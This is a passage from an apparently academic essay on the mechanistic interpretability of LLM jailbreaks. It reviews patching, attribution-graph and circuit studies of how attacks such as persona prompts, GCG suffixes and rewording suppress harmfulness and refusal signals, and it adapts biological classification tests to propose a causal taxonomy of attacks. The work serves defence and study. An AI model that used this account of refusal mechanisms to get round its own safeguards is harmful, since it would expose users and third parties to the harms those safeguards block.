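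PAIR is a more serious problem because its refusal signal was not low, and it should have been if all attacks led to a low refusal score. The shared decision must therefore involve more than the refusal direction that Chua and colleagues measured. The best explanation of the evidence so far is that several causes lead to one decision, but nobody has yet traced different attack families through the same model from the first change to the final decision.

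If the explanation is right, the number of families depends on where in the process researchers compare attacks. Grouping by the earliest change could separate persona attacks from rewriting attacks, while grouping by the final decision could put nearly all jailbreaks together. The first grouping would be more useful for repairing a particular weakness, such as a failure to recognise harm in code, and the second for designing a general defence.

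A single defence may work against jailbreaks with different internal causes. Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together on harmful requests, both at the end of the prompt and during the reply. An attack that suppressed only one signal should fail. Across four jailbreak attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 on Qwen2.5 7B. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so linking the signals may not account for the whole improvement.

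## Grouping attacks by causal analysis of the model

Much of the internal evidence so far consists of averages, such as one direction for each type of attack, which can hide differences between prompts of the same type. Kumar and Ahuja therefore look for the smallest set of internal changes that would reverse a single successful jailbreak. They expect these changes to vary with the attack and with the kind of harm requested, since a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. If they are right, a taxonomy should group jailbreaks that need the same internal changes, even if the prompts look very different.

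### How LOCA explains one jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA (for "local, causal"), is a form of activation patching that changes one SAE feature at one token at a time. It works within a single layer and has four steps:

1. Match the tokens of the jailbreak with those of the refused plain request, repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request where the lengths differ. The formatting tokens after the instruction are the same in both prompts, so LOCA pairs these one to one.
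2. For every token of the jailbreak and every SAE feature, estimate what would happen if that feature took the value it had at the matching token of the refused request.
3. Apply the one patch that should bring the model closest to its original refusal, and leave everything else alone.
4. Repeat the estimates with that patch in place, apply the next best patch, and continue until refusal returns. The experiments allowed up to 20 patches.

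Trying every patch would take far too long. A prompt of 200 tokens and an SAE with 100,000 features give 20 million possible patches. LOCA instead uses a first-order estimate, which treats the effect of a patch as a straight line:

d(i, v) = [∇KL · v] × [(h_o − h_j) · v]

Here i is a token position in the jailbreak, v is the direction of a feature, h_j is the jailbreak's activation at that position, and h_o is the activation at the matching token of the refused request. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply are from those it had when it refused, and is zero when the two sets are identical. ∇KL, the gradient, describes how KL responds to small changes in h_j.

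LOCA estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the rate at which KL changes as the feature gets stronger by how much the patch would strengthen the feature. If KL falls by 2 for each unit of the feature, and the patch would add 1.5 units, the estimate is −3. LOCA picks the token and feature with the most negative estimate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81 over 28,000 patches. The errors were largest in the earliest layer.

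The estimates need repeating because patches interact. Two features may carry much the same information, so once one is restored, restoring the other adds little. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on Gemma 2 2B. A version that ranked all the patches once at the start did worse than the full method, as did one that also averaged the gradient over all tokens.

### How many changes bring refusal back

LOCA usually needed between six and twelve patches.

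| Model | Layers where refusal generally returned | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 22 | 10 |

LOCA turned every jailbreak back into a refusal at layer 7 of Llama and layer 38 of Gemma 3. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, mostly failed even after 20 patches. The jailbreaks came from Kirch and colleagues' dataset. The LOCA paper is inconsistent about how many it used. Its text gives 225 for Llama and 140 for Gemma 3, but a caption to the same results gives 50. Some types of attack are much more common than others in the sample, because LOCA can only explain attacks that succeeded.

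The results are good evidence that a few specific changes can reverse a jailbreak, but weaker evidence that these are the changes the jailbreak made. When Kumar and Ahuja matched the instruction tokens at random, LOCA worked about as well. They suggest that most words of the plain request carry similar information about safety, so any of them can supply what is missing. In that case, a patch at a particular word can restore refusal even if the attack had not removed the signal from that word.

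The tokens that LOCA patches also depend on the layer. In early layers of Llama, it mostly patched the words of the instruction. In middle layers, it relied more on punctuation and on the formatting tokens after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues located the decision to refuse. Patches in middle layers may therefore restore that decision without showing how the attack changed it. Early layers should be more informative for a taxonomy, but they are harder to interpret.

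In one of Kumar and Ahuja's examples, an AutoDAN prompt gave Llama a privileged persona and asked for help with an illegal purchase. Two patches at layer 11 were enough to counter the attack. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The attack seems to have made the request register less as harmful and more as ordinary coding, and neither effect is obvious from the label "role-play".

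At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five patches, and the features made much less sense. They responded to generic text, website newsletters and logins, and descriptions of chemical companies. The model refused after the last patch, even though that patch strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. A taxonomist could give a plausible description of this attack from the layer 11 features, but would find it hard to connect the layer 3 features with jailbreaks.

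### Following the computation

LOCA identifies features to change but not the route by which they affect the answer. An attribution graph maps that route, with features as points and their influence on one another as links. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared such graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2 7B, each containing a harmless prompt and an attack. Four of the attacks succeeded. The researchers tested whether any of four measures of change between the graphs was associated with success.

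| Measure | Correlation with success (r) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Number of features the attack weakened | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Number of new features under attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Rerouting of computation | 0.461 | 0.010 |

To measure rerouting, they took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and calculated how much each changed:

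rerouting = |weight under attack − weight without attack| / weight without attack

The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its links, so a path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. If the attack reduces the second link to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05 and the rerouting score is 0.75. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks send the computation around the model's safety features instead of switching them off.

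The hypothesis is interesting, but four successes can't support much of a conclusion. Three came from ten prompts that lead the model from a harmless topic to a harmful one, and within those ten the correlation was 0.865. The fourth used a similar approach. Every persona and prefix-injection prompt failed, so the study can't show whether different attack families reroute computation in different ways. The scores are also hard to interpret because the study compared jailbreaks with harmless requests, such as one about cooking, whereas LOCA compares a jailbreak with the same request in plain form. Some of the measured change must therefore come from the harmful subject itself.

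The result also didn't hold up well when the researchers extended it. When they expanded the analysis from the first six layers to the first 16, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.258). Wagle and colleagues attribute this to the networks they trained to break each layer into features, which reproduced some of the added layers poorly. However, the two layers these networks reproduced worst in the whole model, capturing 21% and 44% of the variation, were both among the original six. The rerouting score was zero for all 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, because the two graphs had no paths in common to compare.

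The most important result for a causal taxonomy is that the only intervention failed. For each of the four successful attacks, the researchers switched off the three new features that had become most active, but the model never went back to refusing. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features, and acknowledge that the most active features may not be the ones that matter.

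These graphs also leave out the movement of information between words, because their links stay at one word position. This movement seems to be essential for some attacks. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 300 pairs of GCG attacks, each pair containing a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction. Copying the output of the attention heads at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. This test creates a jailbreak, whereas LOCA's undoes one. Using both tests on the same attack would give a stronger explanation than either alone, because a change that causes the jailbreak and ends it when reversed is unlikely to be incidental.

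### Circuits for particular attacks

Another approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the model's network that can produce a behaviour largely by itself. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025) searched Llama 2 7B for a circuit that makes it agree to jailbreaks. They used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 50 to test it, all from an improved version of GCG. They then removed the circuit for the first token of the model's reply and restored it for the rest.

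With the circuit removed, the model refused 80% of general harmful requests and 48% of requests about hacking and theft. When the researchers instead started the reply with a random token, it refused 30% and 28%. Removing the circuit therefore has a real effect, but perhaps not one specific to jailbreaks. The researchers chose the circuit's roughly 80,000 links, 5% of the model's 1.6 million, for their role in producing an agreeable opening. They didn't test whether removing the circuit also affects replies to harmless requests. Without it, the model often began with repeated tokens and nearly always produced the same output, so much of the effect may come from preventing the usual agreeable first word.

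A study of one attack can't show where the boundaries between families lie. Park, Park and Kang (2025) come closer in *ASGuard* because they applied the same method to three attacks, starting with one that puts a request into the past tense. For each of four models, they built circuits for cases where this attack succeeded and cases where it failed, and kept the attention heads distinctive of success. Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. On Llama 3.1 8B the rate fell from 42% to 29%, so most successful attacks still worked without these heads.

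The researchers then trained the model to refuse past-tense attacks while damping the same heads, which cut their success rate on Llama to 8%. The repaired model also resisted the other two attacks better, although the repair had not targeted them. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and LogiBreak's fell from 30% to 15%. Repairs designed for those attacks did about as well, with rates of 1% and 13%.

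If a repair for one attack works equally well on others, the attacks may share a cause. But the repair also made the model more cautious in general, raising refusals from 29% to 67% on a test of harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that refuses so readily would resist many attacks, whether or not they shared a cause. Comparing the attention heads that the method finds for each attack would be more informative, since a general tendency to refuse would not make the method find the same heads.

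Even a circuit that works for several attack families wouldn't show that they share a mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using tasks unrelated to safety. They scored how well a circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, where 1 is a full match and 0 is none. On Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A single circuit built from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Nearly all its links came from the circuits for the individual tasks, so the method had merged two mechanisms with no indication that they were separate. A researcher who pooled role-play and encoding attacks could likewise mistake two mechanisms for one.

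### Turning explanations into a taxonomy

Nobody appears to have published a jailbreak taxonomy based on causal features, but existing methods suggest how to build one. A researcher would run LOCA on many successful jailbreaks and describe each by the features that had to change.

| Jailbreak | Wording | Features the attack weakened | Features the attack strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persona | Harmful request | Harmless coding |
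| B | Request disguised as code | Harmful request | Harmless coding, technical writing |
| C | Persona | None | Following orders, fiction |

Jaccard similarity is a simple measure of how alike two jailbreaks are. It divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. A and B share two of three features, so their similarity is 0.67. A and C share none of four, so their similarity is 0. Clustering would group A with B and leave C apart, even though A and C both use a persona.

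The researcher could then test the groups as hypotheses. They could take the features that most members of a group share, patch them in new jailbreaks, and see whether refusal returns more often in that group than in the others. Randomly formed groups would provide a baseline. A second model would have different features, so the feature lists could not be reused, but the researcher could check whether the same jailbreaks were grouped together.

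Rai and colleagues tested the closest existing procedure, but only on four simple tasks, such as addition and completing a sequence. They measured how much each link in the model contributed to its answer on each example, clustered the examples by these contributions, and built a circuit for each cluster. When the data mixed different tasks, each cluster contained examples of only one task. This is encouraging, but jailbreak families may differ from one another much less than these tasks do.

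Separating variants of a single task was harder. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants and found seven in which neither variant's circuit worked for the other. Their clustering kept the two variants largely apart in all seven pairs, and in four of them different circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit worked for both variants, the clusters were not consistently clearer than random groups. The researchers also had to set the number of groups in these tests, because the method otherwise produced too many. Someone classifying jailbreaks wouldn't know the right number, and there is still no settled way to assign a new example to an existing group.

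Another study gives some idea of what a jailbreak taxonomy might find. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request. They compared the features only on the words of the request, with and without the surrounding text, which should reduce the influence of the attack's wording. They also discarded features that changed in more than 95% of cases, because these changes probably reflected the style of the templates.

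The researchers selected features from five attacks that wrap the request in fixed text. Shifting those features back made four models safer against PAIR and against seven attack types left out of the selection, six of which rewrite the request. The researchers infer that the features are part of the jailbreaking mechanism, not the formatting. If so, these attacks might form one large causal family. But the features could also act on a late step that all the attacks share, as in the transfer tests by Ball and colleagues. Stronger steering also tended to make the models worse at following ordinary instructions. The researchers pooled the five attacks before selecting features. Selecting features separately for each attack would give five lists to compare, which is the first step in building a taxonomy.

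### Why the groups might not be reliable

The comparison of feature lists assumes that the feature labels are accurate. Kumar and Ahuja took most of their interpretations from Neuronpedia, a website that shows the text on which each feature is most active. Such text can be misleading, as the strange features at layer 3 suggest. A wrong label makes a group's name and explanation unreliable, but it doesn't affect the clustering itself, which can use feature numbers alone. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically groups and describes the parts of attribution graphs, scores its descriptions by how well they predict each group's behaviour. The same check could help identify the reliable labels in a jailbreak taxonomy.

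A different SAE might produce different groups, since its features depend on its training data. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama, whose SAE had trained partly on chat text, much easier to interpret than Gemma 2, whose SAE had trained only on general text. An SAE may also contain several features for nearly the same idea. If one jailbreak weakens a feature for violent requests and another weakens a feature for illegal ones, the two jailbreaks have a similarity of 0, although both make harm harder for the model to detect. Merging related features would help, but it requires another clustering, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that no standard method exists to compare such groupings against. Running the procedure with two SAEs on the same model would show how much of the taxonomy depends on the choice of SAE.

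The number of features involved is also uncertain. LOCA reversed most jailbreaks with about ten patches, whereas Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of features. These results are compatible because LOCA chooses new features for each prompt, while a general defence uses one set for all prompts. LOCA's main results also measure success only by the first token of the reply, whereas Assogba and colleagues judged complete answers. A short list of features from LOCA might therefore explain why the model began to comply, but not everything that kept it complying.

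First-token refusal is also a rough measure because some jailbreaks lead the model to open with a refusal and then answer anyway, and others dictate a first word that happens to match the start of a typical refusal. LOCA has almost nothing to correct in these cases because the first tokens already agree. Kumar and Ahuja found matching first words in 10% of successful jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma 2. The matches are concentrated in a few types of attack, so a taxonomy built on LOCA would describe those types badly and might group them together only because the method fails on them.

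Judging the whole reply would solve this but take more work. Kumar and Ahuja did so for 50 jailbreaks on Llama, and LOCA still outperformed the two earlier methods. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of jailbreak failures for testing patches, is better suited to such tests. It pairs each prompt with a reply in which a particular model gave usable harmful help, and leaves out vague or borderline answers. Researchers can use these pairs to check whether a patch removed the harmful help or only changed the opening.

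Some attacks will probably belong to several groups. The AutoDAN example changed two features with different meanings, and the same template might work through other features when the request concerns a different kind of harm. The taxonomy should therefore classify each jailbreak on each request separately. The successes of a family such as role-play would then be split between groups, with perhaps 60% in one causal group and 40% in another. This would be less tidy than the one label per attack that Maple and colleagues use, but it would show how well each family matches a mechanism. The old label would be sound if nearly all of a family's successes fell into one group.

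The groups may also hold for only one model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts that asked a model to work out which of two people received an object, then clustered the circuits. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M gave the same correct answers, but their circuits grouped the prompts differently. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split by the order of the two names, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia 160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the task has nothing to do with refusal.

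Franco and colleagues found that the two groups of prompts used many of the same components in GPT-2, including one attention head that copies the right name into the answer. But the signals reaching that head were very different, and a taxonomy that listed only the components would have missed much of this difference. Two jailbreaks could likewise act through the same attention heads and still work differently, so lists of heads like those from Park and colleagues would need information about the signals the heads receive.

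## Biological tests for whether a group shares a cause

A causal taxonomy of jailbreaks would need some way to show that its groups are better than the ones researchers already use. Biologists have argued for more than sixty years about a similar problem, which is how to tell whether a likeness among organisms has one source or arose several times. Their tests need some adapting, because common ancestry, the central idea in biology, matters much less for attacks. But the tests help clarify what evidence would support a claim that a family of attacks shares a mechanism.

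### Overall similarity or shared novelties

The dispute grew partly out of an attempt to count the species in a little-known genus of bacteria. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls reading up on taxonomic theory and finding little logic in how biologists classified organisms. The hardest problem was how much weight to give each trait. Sneath decided to weight all traits equally, because a trait only seems important when it goes along with many others. Robert Sokal, who was classifying bees, had also begun to use computers for taxonomy, and the two wrote books in 1963 and 1973 on their method, which became known as phenetics. A pheneticist records many traits for each organism, calculates the overall similarity of each pair, and clusters the organisms accordingly.

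The rival school, cladistics, follows the German entomologist Willi Hennig, whose *Phylogenetic Systematics* appeared in English in 1966. Hennig wanted each group to be a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants. Grouping by overall similarity can't guarantee this, since two organisms may look alike only because neither has changed much. He therefore counted only shared derived traits, which are new traits that a group's members inherited from the ancestor in which they arose.

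A small example shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Trait | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on four legs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has teeth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has feathers | No | No | Yes |
| Has a four-chambered heart | No | Yes | Yes |

The lizard and the crocodile match on three of the four traits, while the crocodile and the bird match on only one. A pheneticist would therefore group the crocodile with the lizard. A cladist would first look at a more distant relative, such as a salamander, to see which traits are new. Salamanders walk on four legs and have teeth, so the lizard and the crocodile have kept these traits from an earlier ancestor. Feathers are new, but only the bird has them. The four-chambered heart is the only new trait that two of the animals share, so the cladist groups the crocodile with the bird, and DNA evidence supports this.

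A single trait can mislead, since birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts but evolved them separately. Cladists therefore compare many traits. In the classic version of the method, they prefer the evolutionary tree that requires the fewest trait changes overall.

Clustering prompts by their text is close to phenetics and has the same weakness. Two role-play attacks may be similar mainly in features that harmless role-play also has. Harmless prompts in the same style can serve as the comparison, as the salamander does in the biological example. Features they share with the attacks are poor evidence of why the attacks work, even if those features raise the similarity score, so features found only in the attacks are better candidates.

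### Likeness with and without a shared cause

Homology is likeness inherited from a common ancestor, while convergence is likeness that arises separately in different lineages. The same structures can show both, depending on the level at which biologists compare them. Birds and bats evolved flight independently, so their wings are convergent as wings. But *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997) points out that the same wings are homologous as forelimbs, because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor.

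Claims about jailbreaks need a level too, since attacks with different early effects may end in the same failure to refuse.

Appearance can be a poor guide to cause, as rock pocket mice show. Most of these mice live on pale rock in the deserts of the south-western United States and Mexico, and have sandy coats. On scattered flows of black lava, populations have evolved dark coats, which probably hide them from predators that hunt by sight. *The population genetics of crypsis in vertebrates*, a review of research on camouflage, reports that variants of *Mc1r*, a gene that affects pigment, matched coat colour perfectly on the Pinacate lava flow. But on three flows in New Mexico, Hopi Hoekstra and Michael Nachman (2003) found no association between the gene and coat colour. Mice of the same species had therefore evolved similar dark coats in similar habitats through different genetic changes.

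This research design would suit jailbreaks. The geneticists tested whether a suspected cause tracked the outcome within each population, rather than assuming that a cause found in one place applied everywhere. A researcher could likewise take the successful and failed attempts from one attack family, check whether a drop in the model's harmfulness signal tracks success, and then repeat the check in another family. Pooling the families first could hide a difference between them, much as pooling all the lava flows would have weakened the link with *Mc1r* without showing why.

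The New Mexico result ruled out *Mc1r* as the main explanation for dark coloring on those flows, but it did not show that the three populations became dark for the same reason. De Pinna and Brower (2012) point out that some traits are merely the complement of another trait, so having one in common doesn't imply a shared history. Worms and horses both lack wings, for example, but that doesn't make them a group. Similarly, a taxonomist shouldn't group attacks just because they all leave the harmfulness signal high, since they could defeat refusal in several other ways.

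Structures that look different can also share a cause. Fly wings and chick wings are not homologous as appendages, because animals on the branches between flies and chicks have nothing comparable. Yet cells at the back of both developing wings release closely related signalling proteins, called hedgehog in flies and Sonic hedgehog in chicks. When researchers made cells at the front also produce the protein, both animals developed mirror-image duplicates of their wing structures. Shubin and colleagues call this kind of shared mechanism "deep homology". *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009) extends the idea to eyes and beetle horns.

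Flies and vertebrates may have separately come to use the same genes to build limbs, or they may both have inherited a genetic system that shaped some other outgrowth in an ancestor more than 500 million years ago. Shubin and colleagues favour inheritance, though they concede that a comparison of only two groups could support either view. They also cite *Distal-less*, a gene that is active at the tips of growing appendages in six major groups of animals. They think it unlikely that all six came to use this gene by coincidence, because hundreds of other regulatory genes could have filled the role.

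The transfer experiments by Ball and colleagues resemble the hedgehog result, since one intervention had a similar effect on very different attacks. The evidence that convinced Shubin and colleagues was stronger because it included a specific component that recurred across many groups, even though other components could have served the same function. For jailbreaks, the equivalent evidence would be finding the same few features or attention heads, out of thousands, in separate analyses of each family.

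However, there is a simpler reason to expect jailbreaks to share machinery. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* describes the usual explanation of deep homology, in which separate lineages modify complex structures that already existed in their common ancestor. All attacks on one model likewise act on safety machinery that predates them. Some overlap between attack families is therefore unsurprising, and it is more useful to ask how much of the route to compliance they share.

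### Patterson's three tests

In 1982 the British palaeontologist Colin Patterson proposed three tests for deciding whether two features are homologous. They are similarity, conjunction and congruence.

The similarity test requires detailed correspondence, for instance in position, structure or development, not just a general likeness. The wings of birds and bats pass as forelimbs because both have one bone in the upper arm, two in the forearm, and bones of the wrist and hand. A giant panda's extra "thumb" looks like a digit but fails as one because it is an enlarged wrist bone.

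For jailbreaks, this test requires researchers to compare corresponding parts of the computation. Zhao and colleagues linked the end of the instruction to harmfulness and the end of the full prompt to refusal, so comparing one attack at the end of the instruction with another at the end of the prompt would be like comparing an elbow with a wrist. Correspondence is hard to establish within the instruction because prompts have no fixed structure. Kumar and Ahuja's method worked about as well with randomly matched tokens.

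Conjunction is the rule that two forms of one trait should not occur together in the same organism. Pandas have both a true first digit and an enlarged wrist bone, so the wrist bone can't be their version of the human thumb.

In experiments by Chua and colleagues, a persona attack lowered only the refusal signal, and a rewriting attack lowered only the harmfulness signal. The conjunction test would count these as separate internal changes rather than two forms of the same one, because an attack disguised as code lowered both signals at once.

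The conjunction test is weaker in models than in anatomy. Even in animals, features that occur side by side can share much of their development. Shubin and colleagues describe how removing a single gene, *Antennapedia*, turns a fly's second leg into antenna-like structures, and how activating it in the antenna produces a leg. Legs and antennae fail the conjunction test because a fly has both, but a common genetic programme builds them. Similarly, one earlier change in a model could make two signals low.

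Applying conjunction to the visible techniques in a prompt would be a mistake, because two techniques can both be necessary and still work by the same mechanism. Suppose that a model refuses when its refusal score is above zero, that a plain request scores 3, and that role-play and a false claim of authority each lower the score by 2 in the same way. Either technique alone leaves a score of 1, so the attack fails. Together they bring the score to −1, and the attack succeeds.

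The most important test is congruence, which is whether a trait fits the groups that other traits support. Grouping bats with birds because of their wings would separate bats from other mammals, with which they share hair, milk and many skeletal details. These other traits outweigh the wings, so biologists conclude that wings arose more than once.

The consistency index measures how well one trait fits an evolutionary tree. It divides the smallest number of changes the trait could need on any tree by the number it needs on this one, so a trait that fits perfectly scores 1. Wings could be explained by a single change, but birds and bats gained them separately, so wings score 1/2 = 0.5 on a tree of land vertebrates that leaves out other flyers.

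If researchers had a tree of attacks based on internal measurements, they could score each feature of the wording the same way. Persona wording that arose in three separate branches would score 1/3, which would make "persona" a poor name for a mechanism. The index has known defects. A feature found in only one attack always scores 1, even though it doesn't help group attacks. Scores also tend to fall as a tree gets larger, so researchers shouldn't compare scores between a taxonomy of 20 attacks and one of 200.

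In 1991, Mário de Pinna distinguished primary from secondary homology. A primary homology is a proposal, based on close comparison, that two features correspond. A secondary homology is a proposal that has also passed the test of congruence. By this standard, "role-play" and "encoding" are proposals, and so are "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalisation". Researchers have good reasons for proposing these categories, but including them in a published taxonomy does not test them.

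Some biologists reject the distinction and build trees directly from unaligned DNA sequences, deciding in a single procedure which parts correspond and how the organisms are related. De Pinna and Brower reply that the two stages are still recognisable in that procedure and realistically describe how comparative biologists make discoveries. Either way, the separation matters for jailbreaks. A program could cluster attacks by text and activations together and choose the groups on which the two agree best. Researchers would then need new attacks to test that agreement, because the program had selected for it.

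### How much agreement is more than chance

Patterson's congruence test compares traits using a tree. Jailbreak researchers more often have two flat groupings, one based on the text of the attacks and one based on measurements inside a model. They can compare these with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of attacks belongs together, and corrects for chance in much the same way as kappa.

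Suppose a taxonomy sorts eight attacks by their text into the groups ABCD and EFGH. Each group contains 6 pairs, so the taxonomy puts 12 of the 28 possible pairs together. Now suppose internal measurements give the groups ABCE and DFGH, so that D and E have changed places. Six of those 12 pairs are still together: AB, AC, BC, FG, FH and GH. If the internal groups are ABEF and CDGH instead, only four are: AB, CD, EF and GH.

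| Pairs of attacks | Internal groups ABCE and DFGH | Internal groups ABEF and CDGH |
|---|---|---|
| Together in both groupings | 6 | 4 |
| Together only by text | 6 | 8 |
| Together only by internal measurement | 6 | 8 |
| Apart in both groupings | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

The index is:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. M is the number of pairs each grouping puts together, averaged over the two groupings, which is 12 here. E is the value of S expected by chance, (12 × 12) / 28 = 5.14. The first case gives (6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125. The second gives (4 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14), or about −0.17. Identical groupings score 1, and random groupings average 0.

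Chance agreement here is the average number of shared pairs when the attacks are assigned at random to groups of the same sizes. There are 35 ways to divide eight attacks into two groups of four. One matches the text groups exactly, with 12 shared pairs. Sixteen swap one attack from each group, with 6 shared pairs, and eighteen split both groups evenly, with 4. The average is (12 + 96 + 72) / 35 ≈ 5.14.

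The first result, in which three of the four attacks in each text group stayed together, is little evidence that text and mechanism agree, because random sorting would do at least as well in 17 of the 35 cases, or 49% of the time. Nor does the negative score in the second case mean that they are opposed, since random sorting produces it slightly more than half the time.

A larger sample would make it easier to rule out chance. With 80 attacks in the same proportions, 30 of the 40 in each text group would stay together. The index would rise to 0.24, which is still modest agreement, but random sorting would match it less than once in 10,000 tries.

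However, that calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. Eighty prompts made by lightly editing eight templates would probably behave alike because of the copying, so they provide much less evidence than eighty independent prompts. Biologists have the same problem when they count closely related species as separate cases. To compare jailbreaks fairly, researchers should therefore trace which prompts came from which, then either keep one prompt from each line of copies or shuffle each line as a unit when estimating what would happen by chance.

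The index also works only if each attack belongs to exactly one group in each scheme. The MLCommons taxonomy meets this condition, but the survey by Zhou and colleagues does not, because it gave most methods more than one label. Researchers would need a measure that allows overlapping groups, or could start with attacks that use only one technique.

### Should a classification assume a theory?

Pheneticists answered that biologists could classify organisms without knowing their evolutionary history, and that a classification should not presuppose a theory about that history. If biologists choose traits because a theory implies that those traits matter, they can't use the resulting groups as independent evidence for the theory.

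This is a serious objection to grouping jailbreaks by presumed mechanism. A taxonomist who sorts attacks into "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalisation" can't cite how neatly they sort as evidence that there are two weaknesses. Theories about refusal also change quickly. In 2024 the leading account described refusal as a single direction, but by 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues had found cones with several dimensions. A taxonomy that defined each family by its effect on the original direction would have needed revision within a year, while groups based on a shared template would have stayed the same.

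The two schools don't divide neatly on this question. Patterson belonged to a movement within cladistics that tried to remove assumptions about evolution from the analysis. *On the Independence of Systematics* discusses a 1982 attack on that position by the biologist George Lauder. He argued that groups of organisms owe their identity to their history and not just their traits, and that without some law or natural process behind the clustering, there is little basis for calling any group natural.

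Equal weighting is also not fully neutral, because someone has to decide what counts as one trait. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists JSON and CSV wrappers as separate tactics, so a similarity score that gave each tactic equal weight would count structured containers twice. They would count only once if the list had a single "container" entry. Text embeddings avoid explicit lists, but they weight differences between texts according to their training, which was not designed with jailbreaks in mind.

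Researchers should follow the pheneticists in describing and grouping attacks before they commit to an explanation, and they should publish the features they used so that others can regroup the attacks later. But a record that avoids theory can't by itself establish that a group shares a cause. It may still be enough for recognising members of the group, which is a separate task. Sneath writes that his interests moved from classification to identifying microbes, where numerical methods had become standard in diagnostic instruments. Filters that screen prompts do a similar kind of identification.

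### Where the analogy fails

Homology requires common ancestry, but attacks can share a mechanism without it. Two people who have never seen each other's prompts may both discover that a model fails to recognise harmful requests in computer code. Biologists would call their attacks convergent. A cladist wants to recover history, so would treat convergence as a source of error and refuse to group the attacks on that basis. A safety researcher should group them, since the same repair may stop both. For someone who wants to know why attacks work, convergence can be the most interesting result, because independent discoveries suggest that the weakness lies in the model rather than in one template.

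Another difference is that a mouse carries the genes that colour its coat, whereas the mechanism that makes a prompt succeed is in the model that processes it. The same prompt could keep one model from detecting the harm and override refusal in another. Poisons are similar in this respect. Chemists can classify them by structure or ancestry, but the part of the body a poison affects can differ between species. Anyone who groups jailbreaks by mechanism must therefore specify the model.

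A prompt can also have several ancestors, because attackers copy part of one prompt, add an ending from another, and ask a language model to rewrite the result. The three-part attack that Ball and colleagues used on the Llama models, for example, has at least three possible lines of descent. Bacteria similarly can pass genes to unrelated neighbours, so biologists trace individual genes as well as whole organisms. Researchers could likewise trace the parts of a prompt separately. A single family tree of jailbreaks, and any consistency index calculated on it, would leave out much of this mixing.

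Descent is in some ways easier to study in prompts than in animals, because posts have dates and invented character names are distinctive. But prompts related by descent may not share a mechanism. Shen and colleagues lightly reworded prompts that a new safeguard often blocked, and most of these direct descendants succeeded. Attackers also reword prompts to get past filters, which changes the wording but not the weakness the prompts exploit.

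### Kinds without common ancestry

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds fits jailbreaks better because it doesn't depend on ancestry. On this account, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying cause. Members of a biological species, for example, usually resemble one another because they interbreed, develop in similar ways and face similar conditions. No single property is essential, so an individual that lacks a typical trait still belongs. Because members share a cause, a new fact discovered about several of them will probably hold for others.

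For jailbreaks, the properties might include a weak harmfulness signal, reversal by the same few patches, success on the same models and failure after the same extra training. An attack could lack one of these and still belong to the group. But Boyd's account rules out a family whose members share only a persona if learning how to stop one doesn't help with the others, because that family is only a convenient label for people who read prompts.

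Boyd's account of kinds can also support grouping jailbreaks by wording. People copy successful templates, so the same character names, layout and length recur together. Because copying causes these properties to cluster, the copied templates form a kind in Boyd's sense. That kind supports good predictions about what a text filter will catch, but not necessarily about what retraining will fix. Grouping by wording and grouping by internal mechanism rest on different causes, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

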